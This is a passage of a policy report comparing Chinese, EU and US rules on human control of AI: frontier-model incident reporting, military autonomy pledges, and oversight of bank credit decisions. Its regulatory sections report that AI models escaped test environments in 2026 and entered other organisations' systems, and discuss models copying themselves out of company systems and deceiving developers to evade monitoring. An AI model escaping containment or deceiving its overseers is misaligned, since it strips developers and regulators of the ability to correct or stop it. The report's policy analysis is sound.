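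A signatory must decide in advance how much risk it would accept, test the model, usually with help from outside evaluators, and send the AI Office a report before release. If the risk is too high, it must not go ahead until it has reduced the risk, and it may have to restrict or withdraw a model it has already released. The weakness is that each company chooses its own threshold. One could reject a model that copies itself to an outside server in one test out of a hundred, while another could allow ten. The AI Office can object, but the Code sets no numerical limit for it to cite.

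A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies itself out of the company's systems. It has ten days to report a death and fifteen to report other serious harm.

The Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order the provider to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are strong against a company that wants to sell in Europe, but they would be much less useful against a model that had escaped, because the provider can't withdraw something it no longer controls. The rules are therefore mostly about prevention, and the Commission has to act before the provider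 loses control.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, counts it among the recent legal frameworks that bear on loss of control. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

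Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law lists a model "evading the control" of its developer or user as one way this could happen. Large developers must publish a plan for managing such risks and follow it.

The most useful part covers models that the public can't yet use. A large developer must assess the risk that a model gets around human oversight inside the company, and must send a summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. Loss of control could well begin during internal use, because developers give their newest models difficult work, sometimes with broad permissions, before anyone outside the company has seen them.

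The duty to report incidents is narrow. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in immediate danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into a company's servers, hurt nobody and concealed nothing might not have to be reported under either rule.

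SB 53 doesn't require a shutdown mechanism. Its predecessor, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, the closest American counterpart to China's one-click control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, three weeks after TC260 published version 1.0. Critics of the bill had objected that developers can't shut down open models that other people have downloaded, a problem TC260 hasn't solved either.

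New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. An earlier version would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state dropped the ban in the final negotiations. Illinois also has a frontier-model law, so a California developer may soon have to comply with three states' laws. A federal bill, the AI Risk Evaluation Act, would require developers to put their most advanced models through a government testing programme before release, but Congress has not passed it.

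| Rules | Who assesses the risk | What developers must report | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Framework 3.0 | Companies, third parties, and regulators through spot checks | Nothing, since the Framework is voluntary | The company, if it has built a way to |
| EU, AI Act and Code | The provider, usually with outside evaluators | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days under the Code | The provider; the Commission can order withdrawal |
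| California, SB 53 | The developer | Critical incidents within 15 days, and summaries of internal risks | The developer |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | The developer | Critical incidents within 72 hours | The developer |

Chinese authorities have stronger powers outside the Framework. Under the 2023 measures on generative AI, the CAC can order a company to suspend a public service, and the industry ministry's ethics review covers projects still in development. China also has much shorter deadlines for reporting network security incidents. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report relatively serious incidents within one hour, and most other network operators within four. If an AI agent caused serious damage on a Chinese company's network, officials should hear about it from that company within hours, but they might never hear from the model's developer.

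### What regulators did after the incidents of 2026

In 2026, American and Chinese models escaped their test environments, and some of the American models entered other organisations' systems.

The European Commission has gone furthest in response. By mid-October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, Euronews reported. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. The investigations would be an early test of the powers the Commission gained in August.

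The incidents happened during tests, which makes it harder to apply the law. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore has no authority over such tests. The companies' case is strongest for a model they had not yet released and weaker for one that customers were already using, because the provider's duty to manage systemic risk continues after release. The Commission could also argue that the exemption should not cover a test that reached real companies, whatever the testers intended. If the companies won, the EU's rules would not apply during testing before release, when a new and poorly understood model is most likely to surprise its developer.

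China has a similar gap, since the CAC's measures on generative AI do not cover models that a company develops but does not offer to the public. The ethics review does cover such models, but its reviewers look at plans for monitoring and emergencies and do not supervise the tests.

TC260 responded in September with version 3.0. Besides the box on models that behave unexpectedly, it contains a warning about agents that carry out cyberattacks on their own initiative to complete a legitimate task, and a ten-page appendix on managing agents' risks. This was fast for a standards committee, but companies remain free to ignore the advice, and no Chinese authority has publicly announced an investigation like the one the Commission is planning.

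The Chinese case, which involved Kimi K3 from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, also came to light through foreigners. The Straits Times says the incident happened in a test environment of Britain's AI Security Institute, while Thorbecke attributes the finding to an American firm, Frontier Security. Either way, the Chinese public learned of it from testers abroad, who could examine the model without asking the CAC.

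Anthropic has called for independent monitors inside AI companies. China hasn't proposed this, according to The Straits Times, but its standards let developers commission outside safety assessments and foresee independent researchers testing open models. An outside assessor examines a model at certain times and with the developer's consent, while a monitor inside the company could watch the tests themselves, which is where the 2026 incidents happened.

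Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Thorbecke doubts that it will achieve much, because a hotline helps only after something has gone wrong, and only if the other side answers. During the 2023 spy balloon crisis, the Pentagon tried to reach its Chinese counterparts on a crisis line, but Beijing declined the call. She would prefer that companies and researchers in the two countries share safety information directly. Their engineers would probably recognise a dangerous fault sooner than diplomats, but the companies are competitors, and a detailed account of how a model got past its limits could also help someone repeat it deliberately.

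## What have China and the United States agreed about human control of military AI?

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is still the firmest written commitment the two governments have made on human control of weapons. Two years later the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Xi and Donald Trump had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI. That is much broader than the Lima agreement, but no written statement from the talks between Xi and Trump includes it.

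### The nuclear statement

The two governments published separate accounts of the Lima meeting. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), both presidents endorsed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used the same words in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

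Both English texts add a milder sentence on military AI in general. In the American text, the leaders stressed the need to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner", and in China's English text, the need to adopt "a prudent and responsible attitude". The Chinese-language readout includes the sentence on nuclear weapons (应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定) but omits the one on military AI, so Chinese newspaper readers learned only of the nuclear sentence.

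Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). China had reportedly been reluctant. The Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines* notes that the Chinese readout didn't mention the point until the last sentence of its main body, and that Sullivan called the statement a starting point.

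The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the systems that warn of an attack or suggest a response. If software reports two hundred incoming missiles and a president has ten minutes to react, a human still makes the decision, but bases it on the software's report. Automation bias is a much more serious problem here than when a clerk approves invoices. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review had gone further, promising a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as executing it.

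### Five criteria for an "unacceptable" weapon

For conventional weapons, the main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty under which states have banned weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade. The People's Republic of China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) proposes dividing these weapons into unacceptable ones, which states would ban, and acceptable ones, which they would regulate. Under this proposal, an unacceptable weapon has five characteristics.

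| Criterion | What it means | A weapon that doesn't meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill | A drone that only jams radios |
| Autonomy | No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task | A drone that its operator can redirect in flight |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | A drone with a working recall command |
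| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | A missile that attacks only tanks |
| Evolution | It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expect | A drone whose software stays the same after launch |

China proposes a ban only for weapons with all five characteristics. An army is unlikely to want such a weapon, because a machine that kills indiscriminately and cannot be stopped would endanger the side that launched it. The laws of war also already forbid indiscriminate attacks.

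China's proposed ban would leave many autonomous weapons lawful. For example, it would not cover a swarm of drones that searches a valley for people carrying rifles and shoots them without human approval, if the swarm has a recall command and target-recognition software. Such a swarm would fail to meet at least two of the five criteria for a ban.

Acceptable weapons, in the paper's words, "could have a high degree of autonomy, but are always under human control". Chinese officials had already used this phrase for civilian AI. For weapons, it means that humans can suspend them at any time and that they comply with the laws of war, for instance by distinguishing soldiers from civilians. It doesn't require a human to approve each target. Each country would choose its own safeguards according to its "national situation".

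Many of the weapons that armies want would fit neither of the paper's two categories, acceptable and unacceptable. For example, a missile that hunts for warships after losing radio contact isn't acceptable, because an acceptable weapon must be one that can be suspended at any time. But it isn't unacceptable either, because it doesn't attack everything it sees or learn new abilities.

In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), Gerald Mako of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum calls China's position comfortable and low-risk. China can speak for humanitarian principles while its own programmes stay outside the ban. He finds the approach closer to monitoring than to human approval of every attack. That seems right, though a duty to keep every weapon stoppable would still constrain China if it applied the duty strictly.

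China's position has changed little. Lawfare lists the same five criteria from a 2018 Chinese paper. In April of that year, China's delegation called for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. On the same day, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms, according to CNAS's *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018).

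China says it will support a binding treaty "when conditions are ripe", meaning after states have agreed on definitions and scope. In November 2025, 156 states backed a UN resolution urging faster work on such a treaty. China abstained, and the United States and Russia voted against.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The U.S. Department of Defense has had a rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012 and last rewrote it in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment before launch, by choosing the place, time and kind of target. The requirement does not use the word "control", which would suggest that someone can still change the outcome after launch.

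An article in War on the Rocks defends this choice. It argues that the phrase human "in the loop" implies continuous oversight in combat, which even many older weapons never had. A pilot often can't call back a guided missile after firing it, yet few people think she has lost control of the war. The word "appropriate" is the weakness, because the department that wants the weapon also decides how much human judgment is enough.

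The directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains that the Pentagon sorts weapons into three levels. Weapons in the third level normally need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

| Weapon | Chinese paper of 2022 | US directive |
|---|---|---|
| A drone that attacks only targets its operator has chosen | Acceptable if she can suspend it | Semi-autonomous |
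| A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles while a sailor watches and can stop it | Acceptable | Operator-supervised |
| A drone that picks its own targets after losing radio contact | In neither category | Autonomous; allowed, normally after senior review |

In the third case, China's written standard for an acceptable weapon is stricter than the American one. But the Chinese paper is a proposal to other governments, whereas American officers have to follow their directive.

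The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed vehicles and systems that aren't weapons. If an AI system proposes a thousand targets and officers then bomb them with ordinary aircraft, the directive probably doesn't cover that system, even though it shaped the whole campaign.

In June 2026, Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, a deadline that fell around September, and to review it every year. The new text must ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command. The 2023 wording stands until the department replaces it. The memorandum also requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. The introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* says the memorandum places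 accountability inside the chain of command, not with outside regulators.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill, finished on 10 June, would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A later administration could then no longer drop the phrase by rewriting a directive, but it could still decide what "appropriate" means.

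### No treaty in Geneva, and no help from the EU AI Act

The CCW's members met in November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate a binding agreement. A clear majority was in favour at first, but the CCW works by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed during the last night. At about two in the morning it still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to those words, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the text no longer included the prohibitions.

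The members now have until 2028 to work out an instrument, but they haven't agreed on its legal force. The UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could also be seen less favorably, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The outcome suits governments that want a treaty only when conditions are ripe.

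European law doesn't fill the gap, because Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems that companies or states supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A French maker of armed drones therefore doesn't have to include the stop button described in Article 14. The legislators reasoned that national security is the responsibility of member states and that international law is better suited to regulating warfare. This reasoning is less persuasive because states haven't agreed on any international law specific to these weapons. The Act does apply once a system is used for other purposes, for example if the police buy the drone's recognition software to identify people in a crowd.

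### The summits of 2026

Xi used the Chinese phrase at the White House on 24 September 2026. Standing next to Trump, he said that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). This translation, like China's 2017 plan, refers to human control of AI's development, and Xi didn't mention weapons. Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which the newspaper took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails.

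The written results were modest. The two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to establish a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except for the name of the subject. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, and China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue". The White House had said that the leaders agreed to use "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text released on Saturday used "AI".

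Neither passage mentions human control or specifies whether an "incident" includes a military one, such as a drone firing on a foreign ship by mistake.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi again called for human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), but he gave no details.

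Bessent gave the details in a television interview the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in three ways that are not equivalent.

| Bessent's words | What the pledge would cover |
|---|---|
| Humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" | Everything, down to the route of a supply truck |
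| AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" | Large actions only |
| No "major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | Only the start of a large operation |

Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. China's account, in Thorbecke's report, used the general phrase about keeping AI "always under human control". Bessent may have described accurately what the two men said to each other, but there is no text for a Chinese general to follow or for an American diplomat to cite if China ignores the agreement. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge would work.

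### What counts as a "major military action"?

Bessent didn't define "major". An attack with five hundred drones surely qualifies, but a single drone that sinks a patrol boat may not, even though it could start a war. It is unclear whether a cyberattack on a power grid counts as a military action. An army could also split a large attack into many small ones to stay below the threshold.

"Involved" is looser still, because an officer who orders an offensive on Monday is involved in launching it even if software chooses every target until Friday. If she has to confirm each target, she still cannot check them properly when there are a thousand in a day.

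### Why neither side could check

Human control leaves few traces visible from outside, unlike missiles, which inspectors can count, or silos, which satellites can photograph. A drone that waits for an operator's approval may have the same parts as one that doesn't. The difference could be a software setting, which an army could change on the first day of a war. To check it, inspectors would need the code, the communication logs and the standing orders, from which they would also learn how to defeat the weapon.

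The existing rules rely on states to assess themselves. China is a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires members to review the legality of new weapons, but China discloses very little about its reviews. Other major powers are similarly secretive, and the Lieber Institute essay describes attempts to verify compliance as futile.

A pledge can last without inspections if both sides want to keep it anyway. This is probably true of the nuclear statement, because no president or party leader is likely to want a machine deciding whether to start a nuclear war. On the battlefield, however, the incentives favor weapons that can act without human approval. The US military is preparing for combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, and a drone that needs permission to fire cannot fire once the enemy has jammed its radio. The Pentagon is also setting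 up an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo has set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Each side has reason to suspect that the other will loosen human control of its weapons in a war, and so to prepare to do the same.

The incident channel would let one government ask the other, after a strike, whether a person had ordered it. Answering "yes" would mean that the attack was deliberate. A government that wanted to avoid a war would therefore have good reason to answer "no" if the other side would believe it, even though that answer would mean that the government had broken its pledge.

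## Whose control do the Chinese and Western rules protect?

In both China and the EU, AI rules leave most of the control with the organisation that runs the system. People affected by a decision get their best rights from other laws, on personal data and consumer credit. The state can stop a system in both places, but Chinese rules also set political limits on what AI may do. They protect people much better against companies than against the authorities.

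### Four parties to one loan

A shopkeeper applies to a bank for a loan of 50,000 yuan (roughly €6,000) to replace her home kitchen, and the bank's AI system rejects the application. Four parties could have some control over what happens next: the loan officer who uses the system, the shopkeeper affected by the decision, the bank that runs the system, and the state, which supervises the bank.

Giving control to one of them can take it away from another. If the officer can overrule any score, the bank can't be sure that its staff follow its lending policy. If a regulator switches the system off, the officer has to work without it. If a shopkeeper insists on a human decision, the bank has to do work it bought the software to avoid.

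The word "user" tends to obscure these differences. China's agent Opinions give users the final decision, but a loan applicant isn't a user of the bank's system. In Chinese banking, the user may even be the bank as a whole. The National Financial Regulatory Administration (NFRA), which supervises banks and insurers, applies the principle 谁使用谁负责, "whoever uses it is responsible", where "whoever" means the bank.

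### The refusal in China

The NFRA set out that principle on 18 June 2026 in its *Guiding Opinions on the Safe Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence* in banking and insurance. The economist Dong Ximiao told China Daily that the document was the regulator's first dedicated framework for AI, and that some institutions had been adopting the technology blindly. Policy opinions generally direct officials, but the NFRA also addressed these to the banks it supervises, so few banks will ignore them.

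A bank's risk management committee must approve any high-risk use of AI before it begins. This rule may not cover the shopkeeper's case. In the English translation on the blog of the American legal scholar Larry Catá Backer, credit approval is high-risk whatever kind of AI the bank uses. But in the Chinese sentence, the words for "generative AI" (生成式人工智能) come near the end and can apply to everything before them. On that reading, the committee would have to approve a language model that writes credit assessments, but not an ordinary scoring model that turns income and debts into a number. The broader reading makes more sense, because the NFRA also tells banks to grade all their AI by factors that include its effect on customers. Still, a bank could use the narrower reading to argue that its scoring model doesn't need the committee's approval.

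No outsider has to approve the system for this use. If the bank uses another company's generative model, the model must have completed the CAC's filing procedure, and the bank must report high-risk uses of generative AI to the NFRA. The developer may also need an ethics review, but lending is not on the list of subjects that outside experts re-examine.

Once the system is running, the bank's staff must oversee the key stages of high-risk uses. The bank also needs a point for human review (人工复核节点) wherever an AI model contributes to key decisions that affect customers' rights or have a substantial financial impact. The review requirement isn't limited to generative AI, so it should cover an ordinary scoring model, although a bank might argue that a single kitchen loan isn't a "key decision".

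The NFRA adds a rule with no direct equivalent in the EU AI Act. In high-risk uses, a model that is not explainable enough may only assist, and a person must make the final decision. This is sensible, since a reviewer can hardly correct reasoning that nobody understands. But the bank itself judges whether its model is explainable enough, and the NFRA doesn't specify what the reviewer must know or how long a review should take.

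Chinese bankers seem to want AI in a supporting role anyway. They keep people at the centre of high-stakes decisions because models make things up, according to the AI-generated summary of Caixin Global's *Chinese bankers see AI as a helper not the boss* (2025). The summary also reports that credit limits set with AI at MYbank, an online bank, match those of human specialists more than 90% of the time. The AI may be good at the job, but if the specialists see its figure before choosing their own, the agreement could also come from automation bias.

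The Guiding Opinions give the shopkeeper no rights of her own. The bank must label AI-generated content for customers, and it must keep the original data, the model's reasoning and a record of any thresholds the application triggered. It must keep its logs for at least as long as the business relationship lasts. These records would be useful in a dispute, but the Opinions don't entitle her to see them.

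Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law gives the applicant the right to an explanation and the right to refuse a fully automated decision. The NFRA's safeguard may work against her, because having an employee review every rejection lets the bank argue that the decision wasn't fully automated and that she therefore can't refuse it. A careful officer's review might well help her more than the right to refuse, but she can't find out whether the officer was careful.

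The bank can stop the system and must decide in advance when it would do so in an emergency. It also needs a backup system or a manual procedure, so a shutdown shouldn't leave applicants waiting indefinitely. The NFRA can order the bank to correct faults and promises to deal strictly with violations, though the Opinions set no fines. A breach of the data law could cost the bank much more. Conventus Law, a legal publisher, notes that staff responsible for data violations may also be personally liable, and that fines of 2 million to 10 million yuan apply to violations that endanger national security, which an unfair refusal of a kitchen loan is very unlikely to do.

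The bank and the state are also less separate than this account suggests. *Artificial Intelligence in China's Banking Sector* (Lin, 2026) describes a financial system that state-owned banks dominate. The state both owns and regulates these banks. Officials are unlikely to take an interest in one kitchen, but they can influence lending in general. The Guiding Opinions ask banks to use AI to serve the "real economy", meaning production and trade rather than finance. A bank could do this by tuning its system to favour workshops over kitchens, and a loan officer who reviewed the refusal would probably apply the same policy.

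### The refusal in the EU

If the shopkeeper lives in Lyon, the bank's system is high-risk under the AI Act because it evaluates the creditworthiness of a natural person. In a recital reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's website, the legislators explain that credit scores can determine access to housing, electricity and telecommunications, and that scoring systems may repeat old patterns of discrimination or create new ones.

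From December 2027, the provider of a credit-scoring system must design it so that people can oversee it before selling it, and the bank must assess its effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The provider checks its own compliance, so here too no outside body has to approve the system in advance.

The bank then appoints the overseers. The Act relieves banks of some duties that overlap with financial services law, such as monitoring, but not of the duty of human oversight. The European Banking Authority confirmed this in a letter described in A&O Shearman's *EBA letter on outcome of EBA's EU AI Act mapping exercise* (2025).

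Loan applicants should be able to demand human intervention without waiting for the AI Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) requires member states to give consumers that right whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". They can ask the lender for a clear explanation, including the logic and risks of the processing, give their own view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. France applies the rules that carry out the directive to credit agreements concluded from 20 November 2026, according to *Consumer credit* (2025), a page on the French government's information site, Service-Public.

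The word "involves" makes this right much harder to avoid than the one in China. The bank can't avoid it by having an officer confirm each refusal, because the directive, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, doesn't require the decision to be solely automated. When the bank refuses her, it must also tell her that she has this right, that it used automated processing, and how she can contest the result.

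The directive also bars the bank from using sensitive data about her, such as her health or religion, and from using social networks as a source.

None of this entitles her to the money. The same article allows the bank to lend only if the assessment indicates that she is likely to repay, so the reviewer can't overrule a low score out of sympathy. The reviewer, who works for the bank that refused her, has to find a fault in the assessment, such as income that the software missed, and correct it.

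The directive protects only consumers, so she couldn't rely on it if she wanted the €6,000 for a new counter in her shop. The AI Act might then help. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can obtain an explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of a decision that significantly affects her. This right is unlikely to have much effect before the high-risk rules start in December 2027, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It could therefore help her more with a loan for the counter than with one for the kitchen, where it might add little, as long as the bank's system scored her as a person and not just her shop's sales.

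The officer can stop the system, and the bank must suspend it if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. The authorities can take it off the market. The shopkeeper can complain to them but can't stop the system herself.

| | China | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Checks before use | The bank's risk committee approves high-risk uses, possibly only those with generative AI | The provider checks its own system, and the bank assesses the effects on rights (both from December 2027) |
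| People watching the system | Bank staff at a review point | Overseers whom the bank appoints (from December 2027) |
| What the applicant can demand | An explanation; she can refuse the decision if no person took part | An explanation, a chance to give her view, and a human review, if she borrows as a consumer |
| Power to stop the system | The bank and the regulators | The bank, its overseers and the authorities |
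| Penalties | For the bank, and sometimes for responsible staff | For the bank or the provider |

The applicant in Lyon has stronger rights, but for now the Chinese bank has more specific instructions on how to oversee its AI. Lin draws a common contrast between China's "develop first" approach to AI in banking and the EU's "regulation first" model, which was fair when Lin finished the draft in February 2026. By the end of July, the Chinese regulator had told banks to put people at review points, and the EU had postponed its oversight duties. The contrast still holds for individual rights, which the EU wrote into data protection law years before most banks had AI that needed regulating.

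Lin recommends starting with non-binding principles, then using pilot projects and handbooks to turn them into practical methods, and making binding rules later. The June Opinions fit the early part of this sequence. Lin's evidence is better on how banks work than on what the Chinese government wants, because the regulators interviewed were from Singapore and the Chinese state banks took part through their Singapore operations.

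### Does human control mean Party control?

A sceptic might say that "human control" is a euphemism for control by the Chinese Communist Party. Sheehan and Singer come close to this view in their analysis of the 2025 safety framework when they list, among the Party's fears, the risk that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control".

The Party needs AI to be under human control because it governs through people and can't control a system that no person can control. But human control isn't enough for the Party, because people can fully control a system that the Party doesn't control at all, for example when a dissident runs an open model on his own computer.

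Some Chinese rules also limit what users can have their agents do. The agent Opinions require agents to behave in line with "mainstream societal values" (Geopolitechs translation), and they give users the final decision on the condition that everyone complies with laws, social morality and ethical norms. Suppose the shopkeeper, angry about her loan, tells her own agent to publish posts attacking state banks, and the agent declines. Her right to the final decision probably wouldn't help her. Every country limits what users may do with an agent, for example by prohibiting fraud, but "mainstream societal values" go well beyond the law, and in practice the authorities have the most influence over what counts as mainstream.

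The Opinions also call for using agents in "public opinion guidance" and online content moderation. Such an agent would be under human control, but the humans would work for the state or for a platform that follows the state's instructions.

The phrase matters less in banking, because a credit score seems unlikely to carry a political message. The NFRA also requires AI to comply with "societal values" (社会价值观), but the rest of that provision mostly covers ethics review and algorithmic discrimination.

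The ethics review provides stronger evidence for the sceptic. Outside experts must carry out a second review of systems that can influence public opinion or mobilise society, but not of a system that decides whether thousands of families can borrow. This fits Sheehan and Singer's judgement that control over politically sensitive content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules, while privacy, discrimination and the effects on workers have played a supplementary part.

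The NFRA makes indigenous controllability one of four principles for banks and warns them against depending too much on particular technology suppliers. This protects China against foreign pressure and a bank against a supplier's failure, but it doesn't determine who inside China controls the system, so it is weaker evidence of whose control the rules protect than it seems. Geopolitechs sees the same emphasis in the agent Opinions, although there the departments mainly ask for agents that work with open-source chips, operating systems and models.

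The main evidence against the sceptic is that Chinese law gives ordinary people powers over AI. They can turn off personalised recommendations, leave a companion chatbot, ask a lender for reasons and withhold permission from an AI agent. A government that cared only about its own power wouldn't need to grant these rights. But people use them almost entirely against companies, and a Party that wants to restrain large technology companies also benefits from them. The rights therefore show that human control means more than Party control, but they don't show that it limits the Party.

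The attention to catastrophic risk is harder to explain politically. The 2025 framework warns that extremists and terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposes keeping sensitive material about these weapons out of training data. Any government would want to prevent that. Hong Yanqing, one of the Chinese experts who explained the framework to the public, considers its treatment of such extreme risks one of the most important changes.

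Other Chinese scholars also say little about the Party when they describe human control. Some of them drafted a model AI law that would require developers and service providers to ensure "human supervision and control", according to A&O Shearman's *A mostly fictional account*, which imagines a foreign bank adopting AI for credit decisions in China. The model law lists this duty alongside quality management and security assessments, as a European product safety law might. Scholars who write about Article 24 mostly discuss consumers and platforms.

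None of these accounts argues that human control is a cover for Party control, but that proves little, because a scholar in China could hardly publish such an argument. The question barely arises in official doctrine, because the Party claims to act for the people.

Backer asks whether the Party will be able to control its own AI. He sees the bank Opinions as another layer of the rules that hold officials accountable to the Party. But he argues that the more autonomous AI becomes, the greater the risk that it will begin to direct the people who use it. His argument is theoretical, and he gives no example of this happening. Still, officials are as prone to automation bias as loan officers, so the Party's control over what they approve may sometimes be only formal.

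The Chinese state places itself above everyone else who has control. Users decide within limits that the company sets, which in turn decides within limits that the authorities set. But "human control" does not just mean state control. In an ordinary loan application, the political limits hardly matter, and the rules concern whether a bank employee looks at the file.

### Does Western oversight protect individuals?

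The AI Act began as something closer to a product safety law, although Europeans often present human oversight as a protection for the individual. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) notes that the Commission's first proposal contained duties for companies but no rights for the people their systems affect. The right to an explanation came later, and the European consumer federation BEUC had campaigned for it. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that people can't challenge a decision without knowing the reasons for it. AlgoSoc doubts that the right will change much in practice. Both may be correct, since an explanation tells people what to complain about but doesn't make anyone change the decision.

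The overseer is an employee of the bank or someone it has hired. The bank trains her, assesses her work and can move her to another job. If she reverses many loan refusals and some of those borrowers default, her decisions cost the bank money. Under the European Commission's text of Article 26, she must have authority and support, but she doesn't have to be independent. Under the GDPR, a company may not dismiss or penalise its data protection officer for doing the work. Neither the AI Act nor the Chinese bank rules give overseers comparable protection.

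The high-risk list also leaves out many decisions that matter to people. AFME's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high risk* explains that the list covers only specific uses within each area. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the list, the insurance entry covers pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, so a system that refuses the shopkeeper car insurance isn't included. The credit scoring entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud. If the bank's fraud software mistakes her for a criminal and blocks her application, the AI Act doesn't require anyone to oversee that software, though the GDPR may still give her a right to human intervention.

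The Chinese bank rules are broader here. The NFRA's description of high-risk uses includes insurance underwriting, claims and risk management in general, although the doubt about generative AI applies to these uses too.

In the EU, the provider strongly influences whether a system is on the list. According to William Fry's *High risk AI in financial services*, the Commission's draft guidelines rely mainly on the purpose the provider states in its instructions, technical documentation and advertising. A software company the shopkeeper has never heard of may therefore determine whether anyone has to oversee the decision about her. As a safeguard, a bank that turns an ordinary tool into a credit-scoring system takes on the provider's duties.

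People have the least protection where the state makes the decision. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for national security. It covers police forces, but they don't have to disclose sensitive operational data when they report a risk or a serious incident. A separate directive governs what police must tell the people affected, and it lets countries delay or withhold information to protect an investigation. National law can also restrict the right to an explanation. Someone who can find out why a bank refused her may therefore never learn why a police system flagged her. American agencies' safeguards have a similar gap for national security systems.

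The EU and China both protect people better against a bank than against the police, so they are more alike than one would expect from their slogans. But an EU country has to put its exceptions into law, and people can challenge both the law and its use in independent courts. China's data law also covers state bodies, though no citizen seems to have sued one under it.

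## Does human oversight work in practice?

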